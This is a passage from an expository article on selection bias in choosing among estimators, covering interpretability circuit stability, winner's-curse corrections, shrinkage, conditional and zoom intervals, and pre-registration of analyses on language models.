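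To vary the data, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, sampling prompts from the original set with replacement, and repeated the search on each. The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 0.561. It ranged from 0.33 for one version of Llama on the task with years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verbs. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average exceeds 0.8.

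They then kept the data fixed and ran seven configurations of the method on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The lowest overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits was 0.086 on the task with years and 0.071 on the task with names. These circuits are tiny, so a few edges change the overlap a lot. The 0.071 comes from a 9-edge circuit and a 6-edge circuit that share one edge.

On average, however, changing the method was about as disruptive as resampling the prompts.

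| Task | Average overlap, resampled prompts | Average overlap with the typical circuit, other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Names | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column shows the average of the six other configurations' published overlaps. The comparison is rough because a typical circuit should overlap more with the others than two random circuits do with each other, but it suggests that luck matters a lot when a circuit has only a few edges.

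Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without the gradient shortcut. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the prompts are independent, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. With the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the standard error would be above 10%. More prompts would reduce both standard errors, but edges close to the cutoff could still enter or leave the circuit, and any systematic error in the shortcut would remain.

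One of their comparisons is hard to interpret because the runs must have differed in more than the resampling method. Average overlap was 0.790 for freshly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, both well above the 0.561 for bootstrap samples. They infer that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning than to sampling noise. But the circuits from the generated and paraphrased prompts were also much better. For the basic Llama model on names, the circuit's output differed from the full model's on 15 or 16% of prompts, compared with 66% in the bootstrap runs.

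### Whether different circuits perform the same computation

Two circuits with different edges can do the same thing. Méloux and colleagues call this *non-identifiability* when even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. They point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the instability may come from small samples or crude approximations.

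Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits are interchangeable. They used a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C". They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a fifth condition mixing words in their natural proportions. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of sequences per condition. Their extraction method, the same throughout, removes edges one at a time as long as the model's output hardly changes.

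Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by an average of only 0.385 in the largest model and 0.795 in the smallest. Yet a circuit found on one set of sequences was about as accurate on another set from the same band, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. Edges selected in only one condition improved accuracy in the others by 81 to 97% as much as in their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search draws from a family of interchangeable circuits.

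To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, direct interventions had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected that difference.

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable too, the 73.2% would mainly measure which member of a family each search happened to return. Mahale answers this objection by comparing which examples each circuit gets right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, close to the 59.7% expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

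This is strong evidence against interchangeability if the two circuits in each pair answered the same prompts. But prompts differ between seeds and between variants, and comparing answers to different prompts would give a kappa near zero for any pair of circuits. Calculating kappa separately for each seed and prompt variant would show whether mismatched prompts caused the result.

The corresponding figure from Bayat Makou and colleagues is no more decisive. In all but the smallest model, their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, but circuits with the same average accuracies (88 to 96%) would agree on about 79 to 92% by chance. The case for interchangeable circuits therefore rests on the experiments that moved edges between conditions.

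Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a second method, a version of attribution patching, its circuits were not interchangeable with the originals. In the four larger models, the attribution patching circuits reached an accuracy of only 2 to 15%, against 88 to 96% for the original method's circuits with the same number of edges.

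Averaging makes more sense when only the sample changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that the search selected in at least two of three repetitions, and accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The repetitions differed mainly by chance, so combining them reduced the noise.

The specifications in Mahale's grid estimate more than one quantity. Replacing a signal with zero measures the effect of removing it, while replacing it with the signal from a prompt about other people measures the effect of supplying the wrong names. Each effect has its own true value, so the formulas for selection bias don't apply to a choice between them. The formulas do apply to repeated samples of prompts, and to exact and approximate calculations of the same effect, although an approximation can have its own bias.

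Even for a fixed set of edges, the measured accuracy depends on the test. Researchers often test a circuit by preserving every outgoing connection of each component that contributes at least one edge, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to all five conditions scored 85 percentage points higher on this test than when only those edges were preserved. An analyst who is free to choose between the two tests could gain those 85 points even if neither estimate were noisy.

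## Correcting an estimate after it has been selected

Suppose a researcher has reported 9.1, the smallest of the five estimates in the opening example, and can't collect more data. The researcher can still use the other four estimates to remove much of the error. How to use them depends on what the corrected number should measure.

### Three definitions of the winner's curse

Besides the global and selective winner's curses, which compare the winning estimate with the true value of the best option and of the winning option, Berman and colleagues define *regret*, the true value that a manager loses by adopting an option that isn't the best. The three satisfy

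$$\text{selective curse}=\text{global curse}+\text{regret}.$$

In the earlier example with offsets of 0 and −0.5, these are 0.53, 0.35 and 0.18. Regret depends only on which option the manager picks, so changing the reported number afterwards can't reduce it.

The best correction depends on the target and on how much the treatments differ. In simulations of two treatments with 20 to 100 participants in total, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting (choosing a treatment on one half of the data, scoring it on the other, then swapping the halves) removed bias best when the treatments were equally good. When the treatments differed by 0.2 standard deviations, they recommend cross-fitting for the selective curse and a bootstrap correction for the global curse. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate did best for both curses.

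A researcher who reports the best of twelve layers faces the same choice. If layer 8 scored best, a claim about layer 8 needs a correction for the selective curse, while a claim about the best score any layer can reach needs a correction for the global curse.

If every rung on a ladder is an unbiased estimator of the same quantity, regret is zero and the two curses are equal. If the rungs have offsets, neither correction recovers the true value. In the two-rung example, the true value is 0 and the minimum averages −0.85. Removing the global curse exactly would leave an average of −0.50, and removing the selective curse would leave −0.32.

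### Adding back the expected shortfall

The smallest of several noisy estimates is biased downward, so the most direct remedy is to add the expected shortfall to the reported number. In the opening example, the spread of the five estimates implied a shortfall of 0.80, so the corrected number is 9.1 + 0.80 = 9.90.

The error falls from 0.90 to 0.10. This calculation also holds for correlated errors, as long as every pair of rungs has the same correlation. Errors that all the rungs share affect neither the spread of the five estimates nor the shortfall.

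The correlation matters if the researcher takes the standard error from a formula or from resampling, which includes the shared errors. The table shows the average error that remains after the correction, for five rungs with a standard error of 1. Positive values mean the corrected number is too high.

| True correlation | Researcher assumes 0 | Assumes 0.5 | Assumes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.80 |
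| 0.5 | +0.34 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.45 | 0 |

If the true correlation is 0.9, the uncorrected minimum is only 0.37 too low. A researcher who corrects it as if the estimates were independent makes it 0.80 too high and raises the mean squared error from 1.08 to 1.58.

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) found the same problem in simulations of studies that estimate many effects at once. It compared the squared errors of corrected and uncorrected estimates for the 25 highest and 25 lowest results. At a correlation of 0.8, a correction that assumed independence multiplied the squared error by 2.39, while one that used the true correlation multiplied it by 0.59.

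The paper also offers a bootstrap that doesn't require the researcher to know the correlation. Applied to a minimum, it has three steps:

1. Draw a new sample from the original data with replacement, and recompute every estimate on it.
2. Take the lowest new estimate and subtract the original estimate from the same rung.
3. Repeat this many times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the reported minimum.

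This bootstrap computes all the estimates from each new sample, which preserves their correlations. At a correlation of 0.8, it reduced the squared error to 0.55 times the uncorrected figure.

The bootstrap tends to correct too little when the rungs have equal expected values. It treats the observed differences between rungs as real, although some or all of them come from noise, so it simulates rungs whose expected values are too far apart. For two unbiased rungs with normal errors, it recovers only 71% of the shortfall on average. More data doesn't raise this percentage, because the observed difference shrinks at the same rate as the standard errors.

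A researcher who knows that all the rungs have the same expected value can fix this by changing step 2. For each rung, they subtract the original estimate from the new one, then take the lowest of these differences. The differences all have the same expected value in the simulation, just as the original estimates do in reality.

Assuming the options are equal when they differ causes the opposite error. For three options whose true values are two standard errors apart, Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.21 standard errors. A manager who subtracted the 0.85 that applies to equal options would make the estimate 0.64 standard errors too low on average.

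Even an exact correction removes only the error caused by selection. For the lowest of five TwoNN estimates for the 20-dimensional ball, it would leave the error of 4.47 caused by TwoNN's own bias.

### Shrinkage towards a prior mean

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in *The optimizer's curse*. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst describes the options' plausible true values with a probability distribution, the *prior*. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the estimates, and ranks the options by their updated averages instead of their raw estimates.

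With normal distributions the update is a weighted average. If the true values vary around a mean $m$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and estimate $X_i$ has a standard error of $s_i$, then the updated average is

$$v_i=\alpha_iX_i+(1-\alpha_i)m,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}.$$

For example, suppose the true accuracies of probes at different layers have a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. Then $\alpha=0.5$, and if the best layer scores 80%, its corrected accuracy is 77.5%.

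This removes selection bias because $v_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given all the data. The analyst's choice depends only on the data, so knowing which option was selected adds no information. The argument requires a correct prior. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options with true values of zero, a prior with $m=0$ and $\tau=1$ would only reduce the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.42, because the prior allows for differences between the options that don't exist.

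Shrinkage can also change which option is selected. In the example from *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a nearly exact label on a box of coins reads 50, and the highest of nine noisy labels reads 60. Suppose the prior has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 2, and the standard errors are 0.5 for the nearly exact label and 10 for the noisy ones. The label of 50 then shrinks to 49.7 and the label of 60 to 45.6, so the analyst correctly picks the box labeled 50.

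Without prior information, the analyst can estimate $m$ as the mean of the estimates and $\tau^2$ as their variance minus their average squared standard error. Berman and colleagues consider this most useful when there are many options whose true values plausibly come from one distribution. With few options, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is noisy, and the estimate for an option that really is far better than the rest shrinks too much. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a model that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments.

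On a ladder of unbiased estimators of one quantity, the true values don't vary, so $\tau$ is zero and every estimate shrinks to the mean of the rungs. The five estimates in the opening example have a variance of 0.47. If each has a standard error of 0.69, whose square is also about 0.47, the estimated $\tau^2$ is zero and the corrected minimum is 10.06, the same result as averaging the five estimates directly.

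If the standard errors were only 0.4, the same calculation would attribute most of the spread to real differences between the rungs, and the estimate would rise only from 9.1 to 9.42. The 9.42 estimates the expected value of the winning rung, including its offset. It would be useful to a manager who has to use the winning option, but it isn't the best estimate of the quantity that all five rungs were supposed to measure.

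### Conditional inference

Another approach asks which true values are compatible with the winning estimate, given that it won. If the errors are independent and the runner-up was 9.7, the winner could have been any number below 9.7 but none above it. Its distribution is therefore a normal curve cut off at 9.7. One corrected estimate is the value of $\theta$ for which the winner would fall below 9.1 exactly half the time:

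$$\frac{\Phi\big((9.1-\theta)/0.69\big)}{\Phi\big((9.7-\theta)/0.69\big)}=\frac12.$$

The solution is $\theta=9.39$. This method makes a large correction when the race is close and almost none when the winner is far ahead.

The correction becomes extreme when the two smallest estimates are very close. If the runner-up had been 9.2 instead of 9.7, the corrected estimate would have been about 12.3, which is higher than all five estimates. With a cut-off at 9.2, a result as low as 9.1 is unsurprising even if the true value is far above both numbers, so the data provide little information about the true value. Confidence intervals have the same problem. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) report in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that earlier work had proved that conditional intervals for a winner have infinite expected length.

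In *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, Perry and Witten (2026) compared five estimators of the winner's true mean. They simulated ten independent observations, each with a standard deviation of 1. Nine had a true mean of zero, and they varied the true mean of the tenth. They measured accuracy by average absolute error rather than mean squared error, because the conditional estimator's mean squared error is known to be extremely high.

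When the tenth mean was small, the conditional estimator did worse than the uncorrected estimate. When the tenth mean was large, it was nearly always selected, and the corrected and uncorrected estimates both had an average error of 0.80. Perry and Witten also found that the conditional estimator did worse than the uncorrected one in a related simulation, where researchers estimate an effect only if it is significant. The conditional estimator had less bias for small effects in that simulation, but much more variance.

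The other three estimators add random noise before choosing, and all three had much smaller errors than the conditional estimator when the tenth mean was small. The simplest, *data thinning*, draws a random number $W_i$ with the same standard error $s$ as each estimate $X_i$. It chooses the winner by $X_i+W_i$ and reports $X_i-W_i$. Their covariance is $s^2-s^2=0$, so with normal errors they are independent and the choice doesn't bias the reported value.

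Thinning works like splitting the data in half, but it needs only the estimates and their standard errors. As with splitting, the reported number has twice the variance of the original estimate. When the tenth mean was large, thinning's average error was 1.13 instead of 0.80. *Data carving* reduces this extra variance by choosing the winner from the noisy version but basing the final estimate on the original $X_i$, with an adjustment for the choice. The fifth estimator, *p-carving*, does something similar with p-values. All three may pick a different winner from the one already reported.

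Perry and Witten also tested the methods on the associations between about five million genetic variants and type 2 diabetes. The mean squared error was 6.26 for the conditional estimator and 2.93 for p-carving. For data carving it was 2.33 or 7.35, depending on how much noise they added. The methods selected different numbers of variants, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, report that their Bayesian estimators had less variance than a conditional estimator and did better in studies with low statistical power.

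### The zoom correction

A researcher may be content with a confidence interval that allows for selection. The simplest way is to give every estimate a wider margin, as with intersection bounds, so that the selected estimate's interval is correct at least 95% of the time, whichever estimate is selected. With five estimates and normal errors, the margin is 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96.

That margin is wasteful if most of the rungs had no chance of winning. The *zoom correction* of Zrnic and Fithian spends the 5% error allowance mainly on the serious contenders. For a minimum, it works as follows:

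1. Consider one possible set of true values for all the rungs, and calculate how far each lies above the lowest.
2. Give each rung a margin equal to a common radius $r$ or half its distance from the lowest, whichever is larger. Make $r$ as small as possible while keeping the probability that any estimate misses its true value by more than its margin at 5% or less.
3. Keep this set of true values if every observed estimate lies within its margin.
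4. Repeat for all other possible sets. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest true value of the winning rung among the sets kept.

Rungs far from the lead use almost none of the 5% because their margins are so wide. Zrnic and Fithian prove that a computer needs to check only one set for each possible true value of the winner, which makes the search fast.

The method works under any dependence between the rungs, because in step 2 the researcher can add up the separate probabilities of a miss, and this sum is never less than the probability of at least one miss. A researcher who knows the joint distribution of the errors can simulate them instead, which gives a narrower interval when the correlations are high.

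For the five estimates in the opening example, with a standard error of 0.69, the interval runs from 7.3 to 10.9. This is the same as the simple interval, with a margin of 2.58 standard errors, because any of the five could plausibly have been the smallest. If the other four had been 15 standard errors above the smallest, the margin would have fallen to the usual 1.96. A hybrid method by Andrews and colleagues also keeps conditional intervals from becoming extremely wide, but it requires normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, and it never quite returns to the uncorrected interval.

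The zoom interval covers the expected value of the selected estimator, which equals the true value only if that estimator is unbiased. The interval does not account for any bias.

### Combining all the rungs

When the rungs measure one quantity, the researcher can stop treating one of them as the winner and combine them all. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and don't depend on the results, then

$$E\Big[\sum_i w_iX_i\Big]=\theta+\sum_i w_ib_i.$$

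There is no selection bias, because no estimate gets more weight for being low. The weighted average of the rungs' own offsets remains.

The *precision-weighted mean* weights each rung in proportion to one divided by its squared standard error. The table compares the mean squared error of this estimator with those of the alternatives when all the rungs are unbiased and have independent normal errors.

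| Reported number | Five rungs, standard errors of 1 | Three rungs, standard errors of 1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimate | 1.80 | 5.12 |
| Smallest estimate plus its exact expected shortfall | 0.45 | 2.74 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Precision-weighted mean | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Even after a perfect correction removes its bias, the minimum is less accurate than any of the three combinations, because it still relies on a single extreme result, while the combinations let errors cancel. One very noisy estimate makes the plain mean worse than a single good estimate, but it affects the other two combinations less.

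The five estimates in the opening example have a mean of 10.06 and a median of 10.2. If their errors are independent with a standard error of 0.69, the 95% interval for the mean is 9.5 to 10.7, about a third as wide as the zoom interval. If the rungs share errors, this interval is too narrow, and the researcher can't tell that from the spread of the estimates. The researcher should instead resample the data, recompute the mean of the rungs each time, and base the interval on the variation in those means.

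The median also protects against one badly biased rung. Suppose five rungs have independent errors with a standard error of 1, and one has a bias of −5 while the others are unbiased. On average, the mean is then 1.0 too low and the median only 0.3 too low. If most of the rungs have errors in the same direction, as they did for the 20-dimensional ball, the median does too.

Precision weighting can make offsets worse, because a precise estimator can still be inaccurate. For the 20-dimensional ball, the maximum-likelihood estimates varied much less than the TwoNN estimates but were further from the true value of 20. Weighting by precision would give maximum likelihood 98% of the weight and produce an average of 14.62. The plain mean would be closer, at 15.38.

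Weights calculated from the results can bring back a form of selection. The standard error of a TwoNN estimate is roughly proportional to the dimension, so a sample that gives a low estimate also appears more precise. With estimates of 9 and 11 from two samples of equal size, weights based on the estimated standard errors give an average of 9.8 instead of 10. Weighting by sample size avoids this.

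### What the researcher has to disclose

All of these corrections require a complete list of the estimates the researcher tried. Suppose a researcher tried 20 independent, unbiased rungs with a standard error of 1, but disclosed only the five lowest. On average, adding the shortfall for five rungs would leave the minimum about 0.7 too low, and the mean of the five would be 1.2 too low. The simultaneous interval would use a margin of 2.58 standard errors instead of the 3.02 required for 20 rungs.

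Leaving out a single estimate can also change the correction. In the example of conditional inference, omitting the runner-up of 9.7 would make 10.2 the cut-off, and the corrected estimate would fall from 9.39 to 9.16. Shrinkage has the same weakness, since dropping high estimates lowers the mean towards which the others shrink. A reader who sees only the published 9.1 can't make any of these corrections, and a researcher can make them reliably only by recording every estimate, including those from abandoned attempts.

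## Fixing the estimator in advance

A researcher who commits to one estimator before seeing any results doesn't need a complete list of the alternatives, because no other estimate can affect the reported number. *Pre-registration* lets readers check the commitment: the researcher deposits a dated, unalterable record of the analysis plan before seeing the results. The argument for it has these steps:

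1. The researcher picks a rung without seeing any of the estimates, so the choice can't favour a rung whose error happens to be low in this sample.
2. The reported estimate therefore keeps the rung's own bias $b_j$ and standard error $s_j$. On average it equals $\theta+b_j$, where $\theta$ is the true value.
3. The usual error bar stays valid for that average, however many other rungs the researcher runs later.
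4. If all the rungs estimate one quantity, the only cost is the chance that another rung would have been more accurate.

For an unbiased rung with normal errors, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side contains the true value 95% of the time. Suppose the researcher instead puts that interval around the smallest of several independent estimates. It then contains the true value 88% of the time with five rungs, 60% with 20 and 8% with 100. (The 61% given earlier for five rungs came from a narrower interval, based on the standard deviation of the minimum itself.)

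Committing to one rung loses no accuracy when all the rungs are equally accurate. When they aren't, a careless choice can be worse than reporting the smallest estimate. On the earlier ladder with standard errors of 1, 1 and 3, the smallest estimate has a mean squared error of 5.12. Registering a rung at random gives 3.67 on average, but registering the one with a standard error of 3 gives 9. The plan can also name a combination of rungs, such as their mean.

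A reader can check a registered choice of estimator by comparing the paper with the plan. Even if the author later ran twenty other estimators in private, the registered estimate would have no selection bias. A statistical correction, by contrast, depends on the author's account of what they tried.

Pre-registration does not remove the chosen estimator's bias. For 2,000 points from the 20-dimensional ball, a researcher who registers TwoNN will typically report an interval from about 15.3 to 17.0. Such intervals are valid for TwoNN's average but almost never contain the true dimension, 20. A researcher who wants a low number can also register an estimator that tends to give low estimates, such as maximum likelihood, so the plan has to justify the choice by the estimator's accuracy.

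### A plan for one dimension estimate

The plan below is for an imaginary study of Pythia-410M, a small public language model with 24 layers.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Intrinsic dimension of the activations, at the distances between nearest neighbours in a sample of 2,000 |
| Model and layer | Final checkpoint, identified by a hash of its weight file; output of layer 12 at the 128th token of each passage |
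| Sample | Ten sets of 2,000 passages from a named corpus, each passage from a different document |
| Seeds | Ten numbers computed from a named lottery draw that takes place after registration |
| Estimator | TwoNN, as one divided by the average log ratio, with Euclidean distances, no rescaling and exact duplicates removed; code attached |
| Main result | Mean of the ten estimates, plus or minus 2.26 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$ |
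| Known-answer test | The same code on 100 samples of 2,000 points from each of six shapes: balls and spheres of 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, placed in 1,024 coordinates. An estimator passes if all six averages are within 20% of the truth |
| Fallbacks, in order | CA-PCA, then GRIDE with 16 neighbours, with the settings in the attached code and the same test |
| If all three fail | Report the TwoNN result as a descriptive number and make no claim about the dimension |
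| Secondary results | TwoNN at the other 23 layers, GRIDE at six neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512, and maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours, whatever they show |
| Earlier looks | Every analysis that the researchers have already run on this model or corpus |
| Deviations | Record the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen an estimate; report the planned result as well, unless the code can't produce it |

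A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The multiple is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because a standard deviation calculated from only ten estimates is imprecise.

The known-answer test partly addresses the objection that a plan may lock in a poor estimator. The test doesn't use the activations, so the decision to replace TwoNN with a fallback can't depend on which gives the lower estimate for them. A rule such as "switch to CA-PCA if TwoNN gives an implausible value" would bring selection back, because the choice of estimator would then depend on the result.

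Researchers can compare estimators on artificial data as often as they like before registering, because random errors in those data are unrelated to the errors in the activations. Published tests can also help them choose the tolerance. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, TwoNN's estimate was 19% too low on the 20-dimensional ball, so it would probably fail if the tolerance were 10% instead of 20%.

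Passing would still leave a lot of uncertainty. TwoNN did far worse when the points of that ball followed a skewed distribution, and nobody knows which artificial shape most resembles a model's activations. Using ten samples also narrows the interval without making it more accurate. For the evenly filled 20-dimensional ball, it would extend only about 0.3 either side of an average that is 3.8 too low. The paper should therefore print the errors from the known-answer test next to the interval.

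### A study in which every estimator failed

In their reply to Gröger and colleagues, Shi and colleagues had to follow this kind of fallback rule to its last step. They wanted to predict how the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours changes as the number of images grows from 256 to 16,384. Their theory derives the overlap from how far apart one model places two items that are a given distance apart in the other, so testing it required an estimator of this relationship. They planned to test whether the resulting predictions beat two simple baselines on real data.

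The code passed four of six known-answer checks. In one failure, a fitted curve explained 0.9978 of the variance, just short of the 0.999 the plan required. In the other, the first estimator missed the true overlap by up to 0.057, well outside the tolerance of 0.02. That estimator also failed a check on real data.

Shi and colleagues amended their plan before opening the images for the main test. They changed a check that had narrowly failed so that it measured the curve's fit on the data used to draw it, which is easier to pass. They also replaced an approximation in the estimator and turned to a list of at most four alternatives prepared in advance. Every candidate failed a preliminary comparison with the two baselines on artificial data, so they did not run the main test and reported the predictor as unvalidated, as their plan required.

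The rule mattered because some of the results looked impressive enough for a researcher without a plan to report as the main finding. At ten neighbours, for example, the unvalidated predictor correctly classified the overlap as falling or flat for all 29 pairs of models, compared with 25 and 4 for the baselines.

The predictor did much worse on other measures. For pairs of a vision model and a language model, each doubling of the number of images typically cut the overlap by about 33%, while the predictor implied a cut of about 15%. Its predictions for these pairs were typically wrong by a factor of 2.86, compared with 2.26 for a baseline that assumed no change.

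The failed comparison isn't evidence against the theory either, because in three of its four parts the artificial data came exactly or approximately from one of the baselines, and an estimator can hardly beat the model that generated the data. The plan prevented an unsupported claim, but it also included a test that even a good estimator would probably have failed.

Shi and colleagues list twelve deviations. In one, they ran a comparison on real data before recording the amendment for the two failed checks, although the plan required the checks to pass first. The comparison used neither check. They also admit that someone edited a script after it had produced its output and didn't log the change. The evidence that one set of predictions came before the scores is file creation times, which outsiders can't verify as easily as a date from a public registry.

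### A dimension test that could not fail

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) measured how nine language models respond to small changes in their weights. They tested eight properties on six of the models and held out the other three for a final check. They had registered the list of properties, the numerical thresholds, how the models were split and the rule for keeping a property.

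Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had not registered all the details of the estimators and fixed the rest only in the code. The dated document also described an older version of the experiment, with a 60-step training run instead of the 300 steps they used. They say this openly and don't claim to have pre-registered the whole set-up.

A registered plan can commit researchers to a useless estimator. In one registered test, researchers wanted to know whether *gradients*, the directions in which training examples would push the weights, vary in only a few dimensions. They computed 32 gradients, subtracted their mean, and counted the dimensions that account for most of the variation. The plan was to conclude that the property held if the count was at most 32, but 32 gradients with their mean subtracted can vary in at most 31 dimensions, so the test could not fail.

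32 vectors whose mean is zero can span at most 31 dimensions, so any data would have passed the test, including pure noise spread over millions of dimensions. The researchers discovered this and repeated the measurement with up to 256 gradients. The estimated dimension kept rising with the number of gradients, so they withdrew the original conclusion.

A known-answer test would have revealed the flaw before registration if it had included data for which the claim was false. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of the flaw in their own plan. The plan compared two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks connecting all the items. The rule required at least 70% of the links shared by both trees to join an item to its nearest neighbour. Such links make up about 85% of a typical tree, so a random selection of links would usually pass.

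Neither flaw is a reason to choose the estimator after seeing the results. The registered threshold made the error in the gradient test easy to see. The researchers could correct it openly because the reason was algebraic and didn't depend on which answer they preferred. The correction also went against the original claim. A change that supported the original claim would need stronger justification, and readers would need to see the results before and after it.

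In the same study, selection makes one negative result more convincing. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested whether changing a model's weights moves its activations in the same direction as a common steering method does. They reported the best match over three layers, which can only favour the claim, and still no model's median reached the threshold.

### How specific plans are

Plans often leave open the choices that allow several estimates. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two forms on the Open Science Framework, a public registry used mainly by social scientists. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions, while the unstructured one gave almost no guidance. They drew 53 plans at random for each form, then dropped one structured plan that had been withdrawn.

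Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that researchers could exploit. A choice scored 0 if the plan left it open, 1 if the plan restricted it partly, 2 if the plan restricted it fully, and 3 if the plan explicitly ruled out alternatives.

The median plan averaged 0.81 on the structured form and 0.57 on the unstructured one. A random structured plan scores higher than a random unstructured one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is large, but even the best plan averaged only 1.47.

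| Choice left completely open | Unstructured form | Structured form |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for drawing conclusions | 85% | 2% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% |
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% |
| Estimation method, software and standard errors | 96% | 90% |

The structured form made almost no difference to the bottom row, which matters most for a ladder of estimators. The form had questions about the statistical model but none about the estimation method or software. It helped most where it had a specific question, so a form for dimension estimates should have specific questions about the estimator, the neighbourhood size and the code version.

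The researchers chose which form to use, so the comparison wasn't an experiment. Those who used the structured form were competing for $1,000 prizes, and reviewers checked that their answers were complete. Some of the difference may come from the prize, the review, or more careful researchers choosing that form. The coders also knew which form they were scoring. On the other hand, the scale was strict, so a plan that named one outcome got credit for excluding others only if it said so explicitly.

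Vagueness is easier to avoid in computational work than in psychology, because a program can't run until every setting has a value. Attaching the code therefore specifies even the choices that the researcher never noticed. The mismatch in Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's registration shows why the code itself needs a date. If only the written description is dated, readers can't tell when the authors settled the details.

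### How closely authors follow their plans

A precise plan helps only if authors follow it or admit where they didn't. Maziarz reviews several studies of this in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* Van den Akker and colleagues found in 2023 that about half of pre-registered psychology experiments did not report all their planned hypotheses. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 pre-registered studies in 2021 and found that only one reported all its deviations. In 2024, van den Akker and colleagues compared plans with papers and also found frequent undisclosed deviations.

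Leaving out a planned result is another form of selection. If an author registers five estimates and publishes only the lowest, the published number has the same bias as an ordinary selected minimum. Readers can discover the other four, but only if they check the registry.

Evidence on whether plans reduce bias is mixed. Among the studies that Maziarz reviews, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) compared economics experiments with and without a detailed analysis plan, and concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce selective analysis. Other studies have found more null results in pre-registered research. But authors who register may differ from those who don't, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of registration. Maziarz also cites Lakens, a defender of pre-registration, who argues that it is too early for an adequate test because many plans are vague and many authors deviate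 from them.

These findings weaken the claim that pre-registration works well as currently practised. They don't affect the statistical argument, which applies to an author who fixes the estimator and then reports it. Readers therefore have to compare the paper with the plan rather than rely on the word "pre-registered". If a dimension estimate comes with code, they can do this by rerunning the code.

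### Private pilots

The date on a plan shows when the author deposited it, but the author may already have known the results. In a study of people, the data may not exist yet when the plan is deposited. With public models and text, an author can run every estimator in private, pick the one that gives the lowest estimate and register it the next day.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that such searches are especially tempting in behavioural experiments on language models, because each run takes few resources and the researcher can vary so many settings. In one demonstration, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's or model's estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Probing a model's activations also takes few resources per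 run and involves many settings.

The bias from a private pilot depends on how much data the pilot shares with the final analysis. Suppose the author tries five equally accurate, independent, unbiased rungs on a fraction $f$ of the data, registers the lowest, and then runs it on all the data. Let $s$ be the standard error on the full data, and assume that each estimate behaves like an average over the data. The pilot's standard error is then $s/\sqrt f$, so its lowest estimate is on average $1.16s/\sqrt f$ too low. The pilot data make up only a fraction $f$ of the final sample, so the final estimate is too low by

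$$f\times\frac{1.16s}{\sqrt f}=1.16\,s\sqrt f.$$

An author who chooses the estimator by piloting on a tenth of the data keeps 32% of the selection bias, and one who pilots on a quarter keeps half. Registering the choice after piloting on all the data does not reduce the bias.

This is why the model plan takes its seeds from a future lottery draw. With seeds 1 to 10, an author could have computed the result before registering. The author can't know which passages the lottery seeds will select, and in a large corpus few of them will overlap with an earlier pilot. Researchers can also use text published after the registration date, or ask another group to run the registered code.

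Using new passages removes the luck of the sample, but the author still knows how the estimators behaved in the pilot. If one of them always gave low estimates, the author can register it and get a low result on any sample. Vaccaro proposes a template in which authors disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Like a statistical correction, this depends on the author's honesty. The known-answer test and the secondary results give readers some protection that doesn't depend on honesty. The test shows whether the registered estimator gives values below the truth, and the secondary results show whether it gives lower values than the alternatives.

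### Pre-hacking by competing teams

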